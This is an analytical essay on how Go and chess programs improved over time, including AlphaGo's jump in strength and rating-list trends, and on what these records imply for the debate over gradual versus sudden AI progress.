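A program that takes stones begins with a lead, so this weakness probably made the ranks inferred from handicap games too low, especially with seven or nine stones. MoGo's games of 2008 are consistent with that. Its opponent, Kim, estimated its rank at 2 or 3 dan, which is higher than its nine-stone win implies but compatible with it, because a win sets only a lower limit. Crazy Stone may have given away a larger lead in its two wins by 2½ points, so those margins don't show that it barely deserved four stones.

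### The choice of handicap

The date of a program's first win at each handicap partly reflects how confident the organisers were, because they usually decided how many stones it received. In 2010 and 2011, no professional on computer-go.info's list gave Zen fewer than five stones on the full board. Zen had reached 5 dan on KGS by June 2011, so it might have won at four stones well before March 2012 if organisers had offered that handicap sooner.

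In some events, the handicap depended on the results of earlier games. The organisers of Takemiya's match announced beforehand that they would start at five stones and change the number by one after the first game. Lian Xiao's match with DolBaram used the same rule, and the handicap rose from four stones to six before the program won. With enough games, this method settles near the number of stones that gives both sides an even chance, but these two matches had only five games in total.

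The choice of handicap matters much less when an estimate includes losses as well as wins. Zen and Crazy Stone scored 10–8 at four stones, whereas they would have won nearly every game if organisers had given them far too many stones.

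## How far did AlphaGo depart from the earlier Go record?

In October 2015 AlphaGo was about four ranks stronger than the best earlier programs when it ran on one machine, and about five ranks stronger on the cluster of computers it used to beat a professional. That lead equals roughly three to nine years of earlier progress, depending mainly on the year from which the trend is measured.

### The tournament

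AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, like Crazy Stone and Zen, but added two large neural networks. A policy network suggested which moves to explore, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo averaged that estimate with the result of a playout.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared AlphaGo with five other programs in an internal tournament that allowed at most 5 seconds a move. The KGS ranks are the highest each program had reached, sometimes with a different version.

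| Program | Processors | Graphics cards | KGS rank | Rating | Rating with four stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | – | 3140 | – |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | – | 2890 | – |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 6 dan | 1929 | 2526 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 6 dan | 1888 | 2413 |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 2 dan | 1298 | 1756 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | – | 1148 | – |
| GNU Go | 1 | – | 5 kyu | 431 | – |

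AlphaGo's single-machine version won 494 of its 495 even games against other programs, losing only to Zen. The distributed version won all its games against other programs and 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, anchored the scale with his rating of 2908. The distributed version beat him 5–0 in a formal match, but he won two of five faster, informal games. AlphaGo's overall score of 8–2 is close to the 79% that its 232-point lead predicts. A member in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* suspected that Fan Hui's rating was too high, because he had earned most of his wins against Europeans who were probably overrated. An error in his rating would not affect the gaps between programs.

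### The gap in ranks

At this level, one KGS rank equals about 230 Elo points. The single-machine version of AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 961 points, or about 4.2 ranks, and the distributed version led it by 1,211 points, or about 5.3 ranks.

Direct games could not have measured these gaps, because a program that wins every game could be ahead by any amount. Weakened versions of AlphaGo linked the full program's rating to those of earlier programs. For example, a version without playouts won 74% of its games against Crazy Stone but lost 99% of its games against the full program. The measured gap therefore depends partly on games between versions of AlphaGo, and self-play can exaggerate differences in strength.

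The handicap games are a better test. The single-machine version gave its opponents four stones and still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. AlphaGo also kept its komi of 7½ points, contrary to the usual handicap rules, so the four stones were worth only three free moves. If each free move is worth one rank, the 77% score adds another 0.9 of a rank and puts AlphaGo 3.9 ranks above Crazy Stone. The same calculation puts it 4.4 ranks above Zen. Both results are close to the 4.2 ranks calculated from the ratings.

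But a free move may have been worth less than 230 points. Four handicap stones, equivalent to three free moves, raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or 199 per move. At 199 points per rank, AlphaGo's lead would be 4.8 ranks.

Games against people give a separate estimate of the distributed version's lead over Crazy Stone and Zen. Those two programs played about 0.8 of a rank below Franz-Josef Dickhut in their slow games with him. computer-go.info gives Dickhut a European rating of about 2540 and Fan Hui one of 2759, a difference of 2.2 amateur grades. AlphaGo's 8–2 score puts it about one rank above Fan Hui. Its total lead over the two programs is therefore four ranks, with a margin of nearly two either way because there were so few games. This estimate roughly agrees with the tournament and does not depend on games between versions of AlphaGo.

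### The jump in years

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same improvement. The table applies this measure to AlphaGo. Each trend is a straight line from an early program's strength to the 6 dan level where programs remained in October 2015.

| Start of the trend | Ranks a year | Single machine (4.2 ranks) | Distributed (5.3 ranks) |
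|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 (HandTalk, 6 kyu) | 0.6 | 6.8 years | 8.6 years |
| September 2006 (GNU Go, 7 kyu) | 1.3 | 3.2 years | 4.0 years |

The choice of starting date matters more than the choice of hardware. The later start halves the jump because it leaves out the slow years before Monte Carlo tree search. The earlier start also depends on a doubtful rank. HandTalk's 1998 loss to Jean-loup Gailly implies that it was much weaker, about 25 kyu if his handicap was 20 stones, as the introduction to computer-go.info states, rather than 17 stones. From 25 kyu, progress averaged 1.7 ranks a year, and the jump shrinks to between 2½ and 3 years. Starting with Jon Diamond's 1973 program, at 20 to 25 kyu, brings the rate back to 0.6 or 0.7 ranks a year and the jump to between six and nine years.

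The answer also depends on whether AlphaGo is compared with the standstill after March 2012 or with the growth before it. Programs gained about 2.2 ranks a year from 2006 to March 2012. At that rate, they would have gained almost eight more ranks by October 2015, and AlphaGo would have been below the trend. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reports that the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off. Measured against the standstill alone, the jump can't be converted into years of progress, because the rate of improvement was zero.

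Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away, but Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expectations to support this. Rémi Coulom, Crazy Stone's programmer, had expected to wait about ten years, while the games researcher Michael Bowling had told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman play would take five years at most. Brundage himself estimated that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule".

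In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. He put the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four or five stones above the programs of 2012, roughly in line with that trend. His jump is smaller than the table's because he extended the trend through the standstill.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that counting in stones might make the jump look predictable in hindsight. He called the rise from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years "a HELL of a leap" and doubted that the earlier programs had reached 5 dan under normal conditions. Christiano answered that he meant a stone as a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph predated AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's doubt about the older ranks has some support, since Zen ranked lower in slower games, but it would not change the estimated jump much. If the best earlier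 program was really 5 dan, the rate since 2006 falls to 1.2 ranks a year and the jump grows to between 3½ and 4½ years of progress, while AlphaGo's lead in the tournament stays the same.

AlphaGo's jump was modest compared with jumps in other technologies. Grace (2020) looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that each added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another five that each added 10 to 100 years. AlphaGo added less than 10 years with any of the starting dates above. AI Impacts estimates that the jump in chess around the arrival of Rybka 3 was worth a little over five years, which is within AlphaGo's range.

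### More hardware, more staff or a new method?

Brundage argued that hardware explained much of AlphaGo's lead. With one graphics card, AlphaGo's rating was only 2181, 1.1 ranks above Crazy Stone. But that low rating may come from a bottleneck, because the single card had to serve 40 parallel searches. This version lost most of its games to a version with eight cards but only one search. A second card raised the rating to 2738, 3.5 ranks above Crazy Stone, and six more cards added only another 152 points.

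The cluster had about 25 times as many processors and 22 times as many graphics cards as the single machine, but it rated only 250 points, or 1.1 ranks, higher. Hardware therefore explains most of the difference between the two versions of AlphaGo, but not most of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone.

To see what the new method contributed, Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and tested it on the same machine:

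| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Playouts only | 1457 |
| Policy and value networks, no playouts | 2177 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Both networks and playouts | 2890 |

Without its networks, AlphaGo was about two ranks weaker than Crazy Stone, even though it had more processors. The policy network put it 2.1 ranks ahead, and the value network added another 2.1. The policy network accounts for more of the lead in the handicap games, where the version without a value network won 53% of its games after giving Crazy Stone four stones. That result puts it about 3.1 ranks ahead, compared with 3.9 for the full program.

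Hardware and method are still hard to separate, because AlphaGo's networks depended on graphics cards in training and in play, and Crazy Stone could not have used those cards without a similar method. Training the policy network on human games took about three weeks on 50 graphics cards, and the two later stages took another eight days.

AlphaGo also had an unusually large team. Brundage counted 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two on Facebook's DarkForest. Christiano thought fast progress was possible because so few people had worked on Go before. But the larger team developed the new method, so the ratings can't show how much the same method would have achieved with fewer people.

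### Was there a gap in the record?

The record of best ranks has no program between Crazy Stone's 6 dan and AlphaGo, but research progressed in between. According to computer-go.info, programmers began to consider this type of neural network for Go in late 2014. The best network another group had published predicted 44.4% of expert moves, while AlphaGo's predicted 57.0%. Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy made the program much stronger.

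An earlier network by four of AlphaGo's developers won 11% of its games against Pachi without searching ahead. AlphaGo's policy network, after further training by self-play, won 85%. If Pachi was equally strong in both tests, the gain was about 660 Elo points. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether there was also a sudden jump inside DeepMind. These two results show that at least one weaker network came first, but not whether progress between them was gradual.

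The same page quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo contained little that was new, and that its technical precursors would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go-playing ability. The public record supports his second claim, since none of the published networks had beaten Zen's rank. His first claim is harder to reconcile with tests of AlphaGo's parts, in which the value network alone added about one to two ranks. Silver and colleagues had to generate 30 million self-play games to train that network.

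### How soon did other programs follow?

Other programs were already improving when DeepMind published its method at the end of January 2016. Brundage noted that DarkForest had reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, up two or three ranks in a few months. An experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan that month, reportedly with the help of neural networks. DeepMind's tournament included neither DarkForest nor this version of Zen. Comparing AlphaGo with this Zen would reduce its lead by about one rank, although Zen reached 7 dan three months after AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui.

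*Zen gets 8 dan on KGS, while CrazyStone run on phone gets 6d* (pookpooi, 2016) reports that by June, Zen was 8 dan on a 12-core computer in games at 15 seconds a move. Crazy Stone held 6 dan on a phone, the rank where Zen had been stuck for years on much larger computers. Zen had gained two ranks in the eight months after Fan Hui's defeat, which was about half of the single-machine AlphaGo's lead.

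Zen's 8-dan rank may have been too high or too low. Zen resigned at once when an opponent was due five or more handicap stones, and those games did not count, which could have raised its rank if it played badly at large handicaps. But it won four of five games against a 9-dan player, though without the usual komi, and one member thought Zen would be 9 dan if it played only even games. KGS ranks stop at 9 dan, so the server was becoming less able to measure the best programs.

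Later in 2016, Zen, running on 44 processor cores and four graphics cards, lost a three-game match without handicap to Cho Chikun 2–1. In March 2017 it won one of three games, also without handicap, against leading professionals from China, Korea and Japan. By then Zen had probably caught up with the AlphaGo of October 2015, though the two never played each other. That took about a year and a half, but Zen's developers could learn from DeepMind's paper, so it doesn't show how long they would have needed on their own.

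### Later versions and the human anchor

Lee Sedol's single win in March 2016 was the last human win in AlphaGo's public games. The British Go Association records that a later version won 60 fast games against top professionals without losing any and then beat Ke Jie 3–0. A perfect score over 60 games makes a lead of less than about 500 rating points unlikely, but it sets no upper limit on the lead.

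From then on, AlphaGo's rating gains came from games against other versions of itself. Grace reports that its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 363 points. The World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie's rating at about 3,700. AlphaGo Zero's rating is higher, but its lead over him has not been measured, because it played no public games against people.

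Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero, was about five years ahead of the trend, then seven to nine, and finally about ten. His calculation used a gap of about 3,200 Elo points between AlphaGo Zero and the programs of 2012. He warned that self-play exaggerates gaps at the top, though no results against people can show by how much.

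## Was progress smooth?

From 1985 to 2020, the top rating on SSDF's list rose by an average of 50 points a year. In the online table of year-end leaders, every leader in that period except those of 2008 to 2011 is within 82 points of a straight line. That looks smooth, but the answer depends on the unit, the interval between measurements, and whether we consider the best program or the whole field. From 2020 to 2023, the top rating rose by only 13 points while a close rival, Komodo, was catching up. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) puts a new version of Komodo more than 100 points above its best version without NNUE.

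### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a way to measure a jump, or discontinuity:

discontinuity = gain since the last data point / earlier gain per year − years since the last data point

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later it reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large.

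The researchers calculate the earlier rate as the average between the first and last points of a period they choose by judgement. They assume linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly follow another curve.

AI Impacts analyzed SSDF's list from 1984 to 2018, assuming a linear trend in Elo, and found no jump that put progress 10 or more years ahead of the trend. The largest jump, in 2008, was about four years. The top ratings at the end of each year give the same figure. They rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2935 in 2007, or 57 points a year, and then by 303 points in 2008. That one-year gain equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump was 4.3 years.

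Subtracting the time since the previous record matters more for Go. If only new records count as data points, AlphaGo's jump comes to at most about 4½ years of progress, because the best rank had already gone 3½ years without improving.

AI Impacts took its chess ratings from Wikipedia and had not verified them. Grace's 2013 graph of SSDF's leaders has the same source, and Our World in Data used a video based on SSDF's lists for the years up to 2019. All three graphs show the same record, so their agreement is not extra evidence that progress was smooth. But errors in that record are unlikely to change AI Impacts' main finding, because the 2008 jump still equals just under four years of progress on the single scale of the July 2020 list.

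The measure is much less reliable when the earlier record is short. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* gives the best one-processor engine on CCRL's and CEGT's slower lists for each year from 2006 to 2021. On CEGT's list the top rating rose by 6 points in 2007 and by 107 in 2008, which would make 2008 a jump of 17 years. On CCRL's list the gains were 43 and 87 points, a jump of one year, although Rybka 3 was the new leader on both lists. To guard against such results, AI Impacts asks whether a jump clearly departs from an established trend, and a single earlier gain doesn't establish one.

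### The slope by period

The table gives the leader's average gain in points a year:

| Period | SSDF | CCRL | CEGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1993 | 67 | – | – |
| 1993–2007 | 50 | – | – |
| 2007–2008 | 303 | 87 | 107 |
| 2008–2012 | −4 | 28 | 38 |
| 2012–2020 | 44 | 40 | 57 |
| 2020–2023 | 4 | – | – |

The top rating on the SSDF list rose by an average of 54 points a year from 1984 to 2020. The rise was faster before 1993 only because of a 196-point jump in 1985, when the Mephisto Amsterdam replaced the Super Constellation as leader. From 1985 to 1993 the average was 51 points a year, almost the same as afterwards.

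Progress was also less steady than the average suggests, and many of the large jumps coincided with new computers. From 1996 to 2008, SSDF's leader moved to a faster computer in 1997, 1999, 2001 and 2008. Those four years account for 620 of the 901 points gained, although some of that came from new programs. In the other eight years, the leader gained an average of 35 points a year.

CCRL and CEGT did not change their hardware in 2008, and their top ratings rose about a third as much as SSDF's. Their gains that year equalled less than one year of progress at SSDF's earlier rate of 57 points a year.

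The four flat years that followed on SSDF's list seem to reflect which engines SSDF tested more than a pause in programming. Grace concluded in 2013 that chess progress had been smooth since the 1960s "except for the past five" years, with a large jump in 2008 and nothing since. But CCRL and CEGT now show their best engines gaining 111 and 151 points between 2008 and 2012. Houdini led both lists from 2011 to 2013 but never appears among SSDF's year-end leaders. In 2012 Houdini 3 was 82 points above Rybka 4 on CCRL's list and 110 above it on CEGT's, so it would probably have led SSDF's list if SSDF had tested it.

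Grace had also looked at CCRL and CEGT, but she used archived editions, and the rating scales had changed between them. All the top engines on CEGT's fast list lost about 200 points at the start of 2012, which she attributed to a change of method. Graham Banks of CCRL told her that the late jumps in its ratings most likely came from experiments with how they were calculated. The rebel13.nl figures seem to avoid this problem because every rating comes from the 2021 lists.

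The jump and standstill in SSDF's top rating largely cancel out. From 2007 to 2012 the rating rose by 57 points a year, the same rate as before 2008.

### The flat years after 2020

The bend after 2020 coincides with draw compression, and it appeared somewhat later on CEGT's list. Stockfish 14 led that list at 3585 in October 2021, and Schüle rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February 2026, a gain of 27 points in more than four years. Over the same period, Stockfish's developers announced gains of 36 to 50 points for each of the four main releases. CEGT's testing conditions may have changed, but probably not enough to hide most of those gains.

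CCRL changed how it calculates ratings in January 2024, which prevents a similar comparison. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 14 led CCRL's Blitz list in 2021 at 3745. Stockfish 17.1 led the CCRL list of May 2026 at 3792, but the 47-point difference reflects both progress and the new method. Banks reported that CCRL's testers were only starting their slower games with Stockfish 19 in September 2026.

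Measuring gains by decisive games alone would probably remove much of this bend. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Kaufman wrote that gains measured this way do not shrink as thinking time increases. He estimated them by testing with openings close to the border between a win and a draw, then doubling the result.

Testers also disagree over how large a step NNUE caused in 2020. CEGT's top rating rose by 125 points that year, compared with an average of 46 a year since 2006, which is a discontinuity of 1.7 years. CCRL's rose by 38, slightly less than its average. When Schröder (2021) posted CCRL's yearly figures in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, another forum member found it "very weird" that they showed no jump.

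Kaufman suspected the rating program BayesElo. In *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, Schröder later put the gain from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 at 43 points on CCRL's list, 95 on CEGT's and 116 on a third list, GRL. Only CCRL used BayesElo. But a member of CCRL reported in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?* that the gain rose only to 52 points when he ran CCRL's games through Ordo, another rating program. Schröder made the same calculation and got 88. The rating program explains little of the difference between CCRL and CEGT if the first result is right, but most of it if Schröder's is.

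### Why a leader's record looks smooth

Yearly measurements hide the size of individual steps. CEGT's gain in 2020 came from two releases, with Stockfish 11 adding 30 points and Stockfish 12 another 95. The second gain equaled about two years of typical progress. It would almost disappear in a series with one measurement every five years, since CEGT's top rating rose by 52 points a year from 2010 to 2015 and by 61 a year from 2015 to 2020.

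The top rating also rises more smoothly than any single program's rating, because it comes from the best of many competing programs, whose jumps come at different times. Suppose that five teams each release a new version every five years, always 250 points stronger than their last, and that one team releases each year. Each team's rating rises in steps of 250 points, but the top rating rises by 50 points every year.

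The choice of endpoints can mislead too. In *Progress over the last 18 years* (December 2024), Banks noted that Stockfish 17 was 950 points above Spike 1.1, which had won CCRL's first amateur championship in 2006. Another member put the gain on CEGT's list at over 1,100. Both figures start from an amateur champion and end with the best engine of any kind. Rybka was already well ahead of Spike in 2006, so the leader's rating rose by less than 950 points.

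The rating lists omit private machines such as Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997. At the end of that year, SSDF's top program was Hiarcs 6, rated 2418. If Deep Blue was as strong as Kasparov, at about 2850, including it would have raised the top rating by more than 400 points, putting it at least seven years ahead of the trend. This comparison is rough because it mixes human and computer ratings and relies on one short match. AI Impacts also notes that winning the match did not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. Deep Blue was less of a surprise when compared with earlier special-purpose machines, since it followed ChipTest and Deep Thought.

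The method of setting the rating level can even hide nearly all of the rise. A forum member called Colin-G has rated nearly 350 engines at home from more than 40,000 games, using EloStat with a fixed level of 2400. His top rating hardly changed over 15 years, while the ratings of old engines fell. Fritz 7 lost 207 points from its 2006 rating, and Chessmaster 9000 lost 348. A graph of his year-end leaders would show almost no progress, although the new engines were clearly beating the old ones. When he recalculated the same games with Ordo, the top dozen engines rated 300 to 500 points higher.

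### What a straight line in Elo means

Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a steady gain in rating can require exponential growth in computing power. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 50 points and that programmers improve nothing else:

| Year | Rating | Computing power | Odds against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1600 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 2100 | 1,024 | 18 to 1 |
| 20 | 2600 | about 1 million | 316 to 1 |
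| 30 | 3100 | about 1 billion | about 5,600 to 1 |

Each year the rating rises by 50 points and the computing power behind it doubles. In reality, better programming supplied part of the gain, so chess needed less extra hardware than this. Grace makes the general point that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other.

The same progress looks more sudden when measured by results against one fixed opponent. Against a player who stays at 2600, the program's expected score rises from 0.3% to 99.7% over 40 years, but the rise from 25% to 75% takes less than eight years. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the program is the better player, changes from no to yes at year 20.

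The slope also depends on which opponents the engines play. Kaufman measured programs by their results against Lc0, using engines that ranged from about 2000 on CCRL's scale to the latest Stockfish. He told Schröder and others that the rating gaps were about a third smaller than on the public lists. If all gaps shrink by the same proportion, a straight line stays straight, but a gain of 50 points a year becomes about 33.

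### How long programs took to pass human players

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts. The period starts in 1957 with a program by Alex Bernstein, which the roboticist Hans Moravec rated at about 800, the level of a human beginner. It ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on SSDF's list, above any human rating before or since. The average gain was 43 points a year, close to the 40 a year that the researcher L. Stephen Coles found for the years after 1960.

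The start and end dates are both uncertain. AI Impacts could not find the source of Moravec's figure, and the end date assumes that SSDF ratings are equivalent to human ratings. If the rating gaps at the top of the list were as exaggerated as Sonas's figures suggest, the top program would have passed the best human in 2008 instead. If Deep Blue's win is counted as the end, the crossing took 40 years, and it took decades with any of these dates.

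Grace estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top human level, from some time before 1987 until AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in 2017. She counts 30 kyu as beginner level. Jon Diamond's 1973 program was already stronger than that, at 20 to 25 kyu, which would make the period at least 44 years.

Programs went from professional level to the top of human play much faster in Go than in chess. AlphaGo took 19 months to go from beating Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, to beating the world's top-ranked player. A chess program gaining 50 points a year would take almost eight years to rise from 2500, roughly grandmaster level, to Carlsen's record rating of 2882.

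### Chess and Go in the debate over gradual AI progress

These records bear on the debate over whether AI will advance gradually or in sudden leaps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected gradual change, with inventions building on one another over decades. Grace's 2013 study looked at chess, Go and five other fields, partly to see how abruptly algorithms improve. She found mostly incremental progress, but warned that easily measured abilities may improve faster than others because people work to improve the measured results.

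Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress, discussed both games in 2021. Christiano asked what a graph of chess strength over time should look like and whether neural networks should show up as a jump. Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that the slope would rise a bit for Deep Blue, level off, and then jump for the "Alpha series". Christiano answered with SSDF's list, whose top rating had risen by 49 points a year from 1985 to 1997 and by 52 a year over the next ten years, so progress did not level off after Deep Blue.

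Christiano added that the last point on his graph came from the first version of Stockfish with a neural network, and that a later version would be needed to see the full effect. Ratings rose by a total of 13 points over SSDF's next three lists of leaders. This is only weak evidence against a jump, because draws between the top engines would have hidden much of any jump.

The best evidence for Christiano's side is that progress in chess was predictable. The average gain from 1985 to the end of 1997 implied that SSDF's top rating would pass Kasparov's record of 2851 in late 2006, and it did pass it that year. A reader in 1997 would have predicted late 2004, which is still close, because the ratings were about 100 points higher until SSDF cut them in August 2000. Rybka 3 later caused the largest jump in 34 years of data, but that jump equaled only four years of average progress.

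Christiano also argued that the two games differed because few people had worked on Go. When many people work on something important, he reasoned, they find improvements early and in small steps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives his view some support. The researchers found ten jumps that each equalled more than a century of progress at previous rates, but they had looked for technologies in which people suspected a jump, so large jumps should be rarer in general than in their sample.

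The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side comes from Go, and AlphaGo is only part of that evidence. In September 2006 the best program was about 7 kyu, and programs had gained 0.4 to 0.5 ranks a year since 1973. At that pace they would have needed at least another 30 years to reach the level of a 9-dan professional, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than ten years later. The trend failed because Monte Carlo tree search sped up progress and neural networks then added a jump. The early ranks are doubtful, but even if Diamond's program was only 30 kyu, the trend would not have reached 9-dan professional level until about 2027.

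Christiano's side can reply that the change of slope gave years of warning, which Hiroshi Yamashita used to make an accurate forecast in 2011. That warning helped only people who noticed the new trend and trusted it over the old one.

Yudkowsky also objected that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry with a smooth measure. SSDF's list is open to this criticism because it leaves out Deep Blue and AlphaZero and combines the work of many competing teams. He added that 95% of the technology for something may produce far less than 95% of its effect. Computer chess ratings rose steadily for decades before a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997.

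Progress in chess and Go does not settle how general AI will develop. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* suggests that progress in these games may have depended mostly on steadily improving hardware, while general AI may depend more on new algorithms or more training data. It also very roughly estimates that chess programs gain 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of hardware, while human brains gain about 300 from each doubling in size. A general AI improving at the higher rate would gain the 382 points from 2500 to Carlsen's record in less than one and a half doublings, while chess programs need between six and thirteen.
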